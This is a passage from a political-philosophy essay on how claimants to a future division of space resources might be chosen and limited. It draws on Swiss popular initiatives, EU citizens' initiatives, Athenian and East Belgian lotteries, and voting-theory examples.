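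He recognises that the first two replies, taken alone, would also let the programmers consult only themselves, since their wiser selves would include the rest of humanity if that were right. His argument therefore rests mostly on the third reply, which is partly about avoiding a fight over who controls the AI. Animals neither sponsor the project nor get angry at being left out. The same reasoning excludes future people, and it would admit AI systems only if they could make trouble. Bonn's organisers had a similar reason to seat armed factions while civil society groups met elsewhere.

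Animals and future people would then depend on living humans to represent them. If one person in ten devoted their whole share to animals and nobody else gave them anything, animals would get a tenth of the resources, however many animals there were. If every animal had a vote instead, the roughly 10<sup>19</sup> insects alive at once would outvote humanity by more than a billion to one. Anyone who wants to include animals must therefore also decide how much weight to give them, and there is no obvious figure.

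A defender of the humans-only list argues in an online debate that every addition invites others. If vegans insist on including animals, believers insist on God, and others insist on trees or their ancestors, and each group refuses to join otherwise, no agreement forms and the strongest decide. A critic in the debate expects a few powerful people to negotiate an ad hoc division whatever anyone proposes, and knows of no bargain that gave everyone in the world equal weight. The critic is probably right about what usually happens, but a simple principle can still help weaker parties by giving them a common demand. Outsiders can also more easily check whether an AI system's instructions follow it.

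Which way of allocating votes or shares seems natural also depends on who is considering it. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers the possibility that powerful civilisations or superintelligences elsewhere already have shared norms. He lists several ways they might count votes, including one per person, one per country, one per civilisation and one per joule of free energy. He warns humans against picking the scheme they find fairest and insisting on it regardless of those norms. On Earth, governments are used to one vote per country in the United Nations General Assembly, so they might not see one share per person as the natural starting point.

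### Barring a claimant, barring an option and capping a share

Admitting everyone has its own dangers. Some value systems treat other beings' suffering as a goal, someone might create new claimants to suit their own purposes, and digital people might copy themselves to gain votes. Organisers can respond with three kinds of limit.

| Limit | What the claimant keeps | What the claimant loses |
|---|---|---|
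| Barring the claimant | Nothing | Its vote, its share and any veto |
| Barring an option | Its vote and its share | One way of using them |
| Capping a share | A vote or share up to the cap | Anything above the cap |

Suppose 100 groups divide a million galaxies equally, and one of them wants to fill its 10,000 galaxies with suffering. Capping that group's share would help little, because even a tenth of the normal share would leave it 1,000 galaxies to fill with suffering. Excluding the group would deny it a say on every other question, and someone would have to find out which applicants secretly shared its aims. A ban on creating suffering deals with the harm directly. It also binds the other 99 groups, some of which might cause suffering through carelessness.

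*Defining the demos* takes a similar approach to the boundary problem. It argues that democracy is about people's agency, so only agents can vote, and many beings with interests are not agents. It therefore proposes limiting what a people may do, much as individuals ordinarily may not injure others. This approach suits animals and future people, who can be harmed even though they cannot vote.

A ban on an option must also apply if talks fail. Otherwise a cruel group could demand concessions in return for not using it. A ban can also effectively exclude a group. If the charter forbade anyone to leave a galaxy unused, preservationists could still take part but could not pursue anything they cared about.

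There should be a cap on the votes anyone can gain by creating new participants. Suppose a company builds a million AI systems that all support its plan for space. If the systems have no interests of their own, counting them separately just multiplies the company's vote, but if they do, barring them would penalise them for how they came to exist. Organisers could proceed before settling whether the systems have interests by giving the company and its systems together only the votes the company would have had alone. The ban on creating suffering could protect the systems in the meantime. But a system that came to disagree with its maker would have a strong case for its own vote.

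Copying could change the electorate even faster. A digital person whose copies doubled in number every day would outnumber eight billion other people after 33 days, given enough computers. Excluding options from the vote would not help, since the copies may want ordinary things, and excluding the copies would deny a vote to people as real as the original. Copying would bring no advantage if all the copies shared the original's single vote.

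That rule becomes harder to defend as the copies lead different lives and come to disagree. It also treats them worse than children, who get a full vote when they grow up. The difference is partly because children take years to raise and often reject their parents' values. But over long periods, ordinary births can have the same effect as copying. A group that grows by 1 per cent a year becomes about 21,000 times larger in a thousand years. Organisers could fix each group's total share on a founding date, but each member of a fast-growing group would then have much less influence than members of other groups.

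The best argument for barring a claimant is that it would use its seat to remove the others, which is also the usual argument for banning a political party. Organisers could first forbid any vote to remove a claimant, without excluding anyone. Exclusion adds protection only if the claimant is likely to break that rule and needs its seat to do so. A claimant strong enough to break the rule by force would be just as dangerous outside the talks.

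## Spreading agenda power through initiatives, petitions and lotteries

A rule against expelling claimants keeps them in the talks, but it doesn't help a value system that the organisers left out or a claimant whose plan the chair refuses to put to a vote. Governments have found several ways to limit officials' control of the agenda. An initiative lets outsiders write a proposal and force a vote on it, a petition obliges officials to answer, and a lottery stops anyone from knowing in advance who will set the agenda.

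### Initiatives in Switzerland

Anyone in Switzerland who collects 100,000 voters' signatures within 18 months can put a constitutional amendment to a national vote. Parliament may advise voters to reject it but may not change the text, according to *Faktenblatt Volksinitiative* (2025), a factsheet from the parliament's staff, the Parlamentsdienste. A parliamentary committee therefore cannot block the proposal by keeping it from a vote.

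Most Swiss initiatives fail. By spring 2026 voters had accepted 26 since 1891, roughly one in ten, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s referendum habit*. In June they rejected a population cap of 10 million by 55 to 45 per cent, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today*, and in September about 70 per cent voted against a stricter definition of neutrality. In November they accepted a ban on fireworks, according to Journal21's *Bundesrat und Parlament* (2026).

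Initiatives can succeed without winning a vote, because parliament may answer with a counter-proposal. A direct counter-proposal goes on the same ballot, while an indirect one is usually an ordinary law, which parliament can make conditional on the initiative's withdrawal or defeat. The factsheet's figures for initiatives that parliament opposed between late 2007 and early 2025 add up as follows.

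| Parliament's response | Initiatives | Withdrawn | Rejected by voters | Accepted by voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counter-proposal | 58 | 5 | 50 | 3 |
| Indirect counter-proposal | 26 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Direct counter-proposal | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

Organisers withdrew more than half of the initiatives that received a counter-proposal, presumably because they had won part of what they wanted. Parliament probably makes more concessions when an initiative looks likely to pass, so the table does not show how the other 58 would have fared with a counter-proposal.

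Until 1987 a direct counter-proposal could also prevent change by splitting the votes of those who wanted it, because voters could approve only one of the two texts. If 35 per cent preferred the initiative, 25 per cent preferred the counter-proposal and 40 per cent wanted neither, both failed, although 60 per cent wanted change. Voters may now approve both and mark which should take effect if both pass.

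Under the present rule, counter-proposals penalise extreme initiatives. Suppose again that 20 per cent of the galaxies are open to settlement by default and the median voter wants 50. Organisers who want as much settlement as possible could win by proposing 79 if nobody could make a counter-proposal. But a parliament that wants as little as possible can win by offering 22, which is slightly closer to 50. If the organisers propose 50, no counter-proposal can beat it.

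Parliament also decides whether an initiative is valid, which makes it a gatekeeper again. Bühlmann and Hirter (2025), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, list the four initiatives Parliament has voided since 1891. Parliament found that one was impossible to carry out (1955), two combined unrelated subjects (1977 and 1995), and one on asylum violated peremptory international law, the small set of rules that bind every state (1996). It also struck out part of an initiative on deporting foreign criminals, a narrow definition of the international law that initiatives must respect.

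Parliament's power to invalidate initiatives has stayed small, partly because both chambers must agree that a text is invalid. In 2013 the government suggested also voiding initiatives that violate the core of basic rights, but dropped the idea after only one party supported it. Critics object that a court should judge validity instead of a political body. The signature requirement stops far more initiatives than parliament does. Of the 539 launched by April 2025, 153 failed to collect enough signatures.

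### Money and signatures

The original threshold of 50,000 signatures was about 8 per cent of the Swiss electorate in 1891. Today's threshold of 100,000 is about 2 per cent, according to Le News' *Chart of the week the rising number of popular initiatives in Switzerland* (2022). Money has also made signatures easier to collect. A retired politician cited a saying that a million francs can buy 100,000 signatures, in a Financial Times article republished by Swissinfo. Data from two Swiss universities show that parties, interest groups and campaign organisations launch a growing share of initiatives. The authorities have found forged signatures in several cases, and in January 2026 they searched signature-collection companies.

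Paid signature collection is difficult to limit in the United States. The Supreme Court struck down Colorado's ban on paying collectors in 1988, and the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Initiative and Referendum in the 21st Century* says the courts have made both signature collection and campaign finance hard to regulate.

Buying a place on the ballot is still much easier than buying a majority. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found that business groups in American states were better at blocking initiatives than at passing their own. For small value systems, the signature requirement may be the more serious obstacle. A few rich backers could pay for a petition for an idea hardly anyone holds, while a poor group with many more followers might never reach the ballot.

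### Laws that anticipate an initiative

Legislators may change a law because they expect an initiative. *Legislative Response to the Threat of Popular Initiatives* (Gerber 1996) uses a spatial model to work out when this should happen. Suppose legislators want a policy at 20, the median voter wants 50, and an outside group wants 60. The legislators would pass 20 if there were no initiatives, but with initiatives the group could propose 60 and win.

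If a campaign costs the group as much as a ten-point policy gain is worth to it, the legislators can prevent the campaign by passing 45. An initiative could then win only with a figure below 55, and a gain of less than ten points would not repay the cost. If a campaign costs the equivalent of 40 points or more, the legislators can safely stay at 20. An expensive procedure therefore gives outsiders little influence even if they have a legal right to use it.

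Gerber examined state laws requiring parents' consent or notification before a minor's abortion. Legislatures in states with initiatives came closer to the median voter's view, even though voters seldom used them, according to adambrown.info's notes on the paper. The economist Matsusaka also describes policy differences that cannot be traced to a ballot measure and apparently came from legislators' own decisions.

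However, Edward Lascher, Michael Hagen and Steven Rochlin reported in 1996 that policy did not follow public opinion more closely in states with initiatives. States that adopted initiatives may also have differed from the others beforehand, so comparing them cannot fully isolate the effect of the threat.

### Petitions that require an answer

The European Citizens' Initiative is a petition, despite its name. Organisers need one million signatures from citizens of seven EU countries, with a minimum number in each, according to *A heavy blow to direct democracy*, a statement by EFA, a party that campaigns for minority nations. The European Commission, which drafts nearly all EU laws, must then reply but need not propose anything.

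People have launched more than 120 European Citizens' Initiatives since 2011, according to The Brussels Times' *European Citizens’ Initiative turns 15, drives EU law with 20 million voices* (2026). Only 12 had received a formal reply by March 2026, according to the European Commission's *New webpage results European citizens initiatives* (2026). The Commission says earlier campaigns on drinking water, bees and shark fins led to new laws.

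Other successful petitions have produced much less. End the Cage Age collected 1.4 million signatures, and in 2021 the Commission promised to propose a ban on caged farming by the end of 2023. It has still not done so, and the organisers have taken it to court, according to The Good Lobby's *My voice my choice wins but other ECI still await* (2026). My Voice, My Choice asked for EU money to help women get abortions. The Commission declined to create a fund but said that governments could use an existing one. The Commission also refused to propose laws in response to a petition on minority languages and cultures, and the EU's highest court upheld the refusal.

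Brandt (2026) notes in *From Petition to Policy* that doubts about the procedure's practical influence persist more than a decade after its launch. Still, a petition can turn a nondecision into an open decision. Gary's activists could not get US Steel to say whether it supported clean air rules, whereas the European Commission has to give a public answer that campaigners can criticise and sometimes challenge in court. This could help value systems that officials would rather not discuss. People can also petition on behalf of animals, which can't petition for themselves. In June 2026 the Commission responded to one such petition by publishing a plan for phasing out animal tests of chemical safety.

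The Commission also decides which petitions to register, and organisers cannot start collecting signatures until theirs is registered. It therefore controls both which petitions go ahead and what results from them, while outsiders can only apply pressure between those two decisions.

### Councils chosen by lot

Classical Athens used lotteries to stop anyone from keeping control of the agenda. The Assembly, open to all adult male citizens, could decide only matters that the Council of 500 had put before it. Each year a lottery chose 50 councillors from each of ten tribes, and nobody could serve more than twice in his life. The ten groups of councillors took turns running daily business, and another lottery chose a new chairman every day. Since nobody could be chairman twice, about seven councillors in ten held the post during their year.

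A politician who won over one year's councillors had to start again with the next year's. But the lottery drew only from male citizens over 30, so women, slaves and resident foreigners could not serve.

East Belgium, a small German-speaking region, has had a modern version since 2019. A permanent council of 24 people picks topics for temporary citizens' assemblies, which make recommendations to the regional parliament. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) explains that members of both bodies are chosen by lottery, with councillors drawn from people who have already sat in an assembly. Politicians may suggest topics, but Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* stresses that they have no control over the choice.

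Carnegie UK credits the assemblies with a ban on smartphones in schools, easier access to low-income housing and money to attract young people to nursing. The phone ban may not be due to the assemblies, since French-speaking schools in Belgium introduced one the same year. A government report of February 2026 said that many of the housing assembly's proposals had become part of laws and longer-term projects, but Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing* notes that no official list shows which. In spring 2026, parliamentary committees were still discussing a seventh assembly's ideas about old age.

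The council controls the topics, but somebody else may control what the assemblies hear about them. According to Carnegie UK, an employee of the parliament supplies the information, invites the experts and selects the moderator. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* says instead that the assembly words its own question and picks its experts. Even if the assembly does choose, people new to a subject will probably rely on names the staff suggest. Letting opposing sides brief the members is safer. In a trial that began in 2019 in the Swiss town of Sion, 20 voters chosen by lot heard from experts and both campaigns before writing a one-page report on a national vote.

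Small councils can also miss small groups. If 5 per cent of a population hold some value system and a lottery draws 24 people, the chance that none of them holds it is 0.95<sup>24</sup>, or about 29 per cent. For a value system held by 1 per cent, the chance is 79 per cent with 24 members and below 1 per cent with 500. Regular new draws would give a missed group further chances, which it would not get if a council met only once to write a charter for space.

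### Random proposers and guaranteed proposals

If the three blocs that disagree about a galaxy use lotteries to set the order of votes or pick a proposer, majorities still prefer bliss to wilderness, wilderness to settlement and settlement to bliss. In the table, a proposer makes a single offer, and the default takes effect if that offer fails.

| Procedure | Chance of bliss | Chance of wilderness | Chance of settlement |
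|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper strikes out settlement | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random order of votes | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Random proposer, default is wilderness | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Random proposer, default is worst for everyone | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A random order gives each option an equal chance of winning, whether the voters are sincere or look ahead, because each of the three orders produces a different winner in both cases.

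A random proposer gives equal chances only if the default is equally bad for everyone. When the default is wilderness, hedonists propose bliss and win with the traditionalists' votes. Traditionalists also propose bliss, because the other two blocs prefer wilderness to settlement and would vote settlement down. Preservationists make no proposal. Settlement therefore has no chance, although its supporters were as likely as anyone else to be chosen as proposer. Whoever sets the default can rule out an option without changing the lottery.

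Random dictatorship, which adopts the favourite option of one randomly chosen voter, needs neither a proposer nor a default. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that with three or more options, lotteries over which voter decides are the only rules based on rankings under which voters never gain by misreporting their preferences and the chosen option is never one that everyone likes less than another. But a single draw for all of space could give everything to a group with 1 per cent support. Separate draws for each of a million galaxies would give that group close to 10,000 of them, and groups could then trade. A ban on creating suffering would still be necessary, since some of the winners might be cruel.

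Guaranteed proposals limit a gatekeeper's power to keep options off the menu. If every claimant may add one option, a gatekeeper can no longer get bliss by striking out settlement, because the traditionalists will put it back. But that restores the majority cycle, so a chair who picks the order of votes can still choose the winner. Removing both powers would require giving each bloc a guaranteed proposal and setting the order of votes at random.

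The guarantee helps more when there is a Condorcet winner. If preservationists rank bliss second and settlement last, a gatekeeper can get wilderness only by taking bliss off the agenda. Once the hedonists can put it back, bliss beats both rivals whatever the order of voting, and no lottery is needed. Neither the guarantee nor a lottery helps a value system that is not a claimant, since it can't make a proposal or enter the draw.

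### Ways to reopen a division of space

An organiser could give supporters of barred value systems a right to apply again. A fixed number of signatures, or the support of one existing claimant, might be enough to require a hearing. The existing claimants should not decide alone, because each would usually lose part of its share to a newcomer. A large panel chosen by lot would have less at stake, and the applicant and its opponents could both brief it. To stop repeated applications from filling the calendar, the charter could require new evidence or more signatures after each refusal.

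Reserving resources for newcomers would reduce what existing claimants lose by admitting them. If five claimants each take 18 per cent of the galaxies and leave 10 per cent for a sixth, admitting the sixth takes nothing from them. But if the five will divide the reserve when nobody else qualifies, each gains 2 per cent of the galaxies by keeping the sixth out. An unclaimed reserve should therefore stay unused, or go to something that none of the five especially wants.

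Fixing the default early can also limit agenda power, because a chair who does not know which parties will be strong cannot choose a default to suit them. This works less well against people who know what they value. Preservationists will prefer a default that leaves galaxies untouched, however uncertain they are about their future power. Early rules also become outdated. Switzerland's signature threshold was a fixed number, so it fell as a share of the electorate as the electorate grew. A charter could avoid this problem by setting the threshold as a percentage.

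Reviews on fixed dates give excluded groups another chance without requiring them to first persuade anyone to reopen the charter. New York must ask its voters every 20 years whether to hold a constitutional convention, and legislators cannot keep the question off the ballot. Voters said no in 1977, 1997 and 2017, so a guaranteed question need not cause much instability. A review of an agreement on space would achieve little if settlers had already left for every galaxy, which is one reason to release resources in stages.

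The charter also has to say what happens if a review ends without agreement. If the whole charter lapses, any claimant strong enough to block agreement can threaten chaos. If it continues unchanged, the claimants who benefit from it can keep it in place by refusing to agree. One compromise would protect existing settlements and leave all other galaxies unused until the parties agree, but preservationists would then have a reason to prevent agreement.

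Participants in a review can also abolish later reviews. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent, so countries without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to demand faster disarmament in return for another renewal. Claimants who want to keep this leverage could require unanimous consent to cancel a review.
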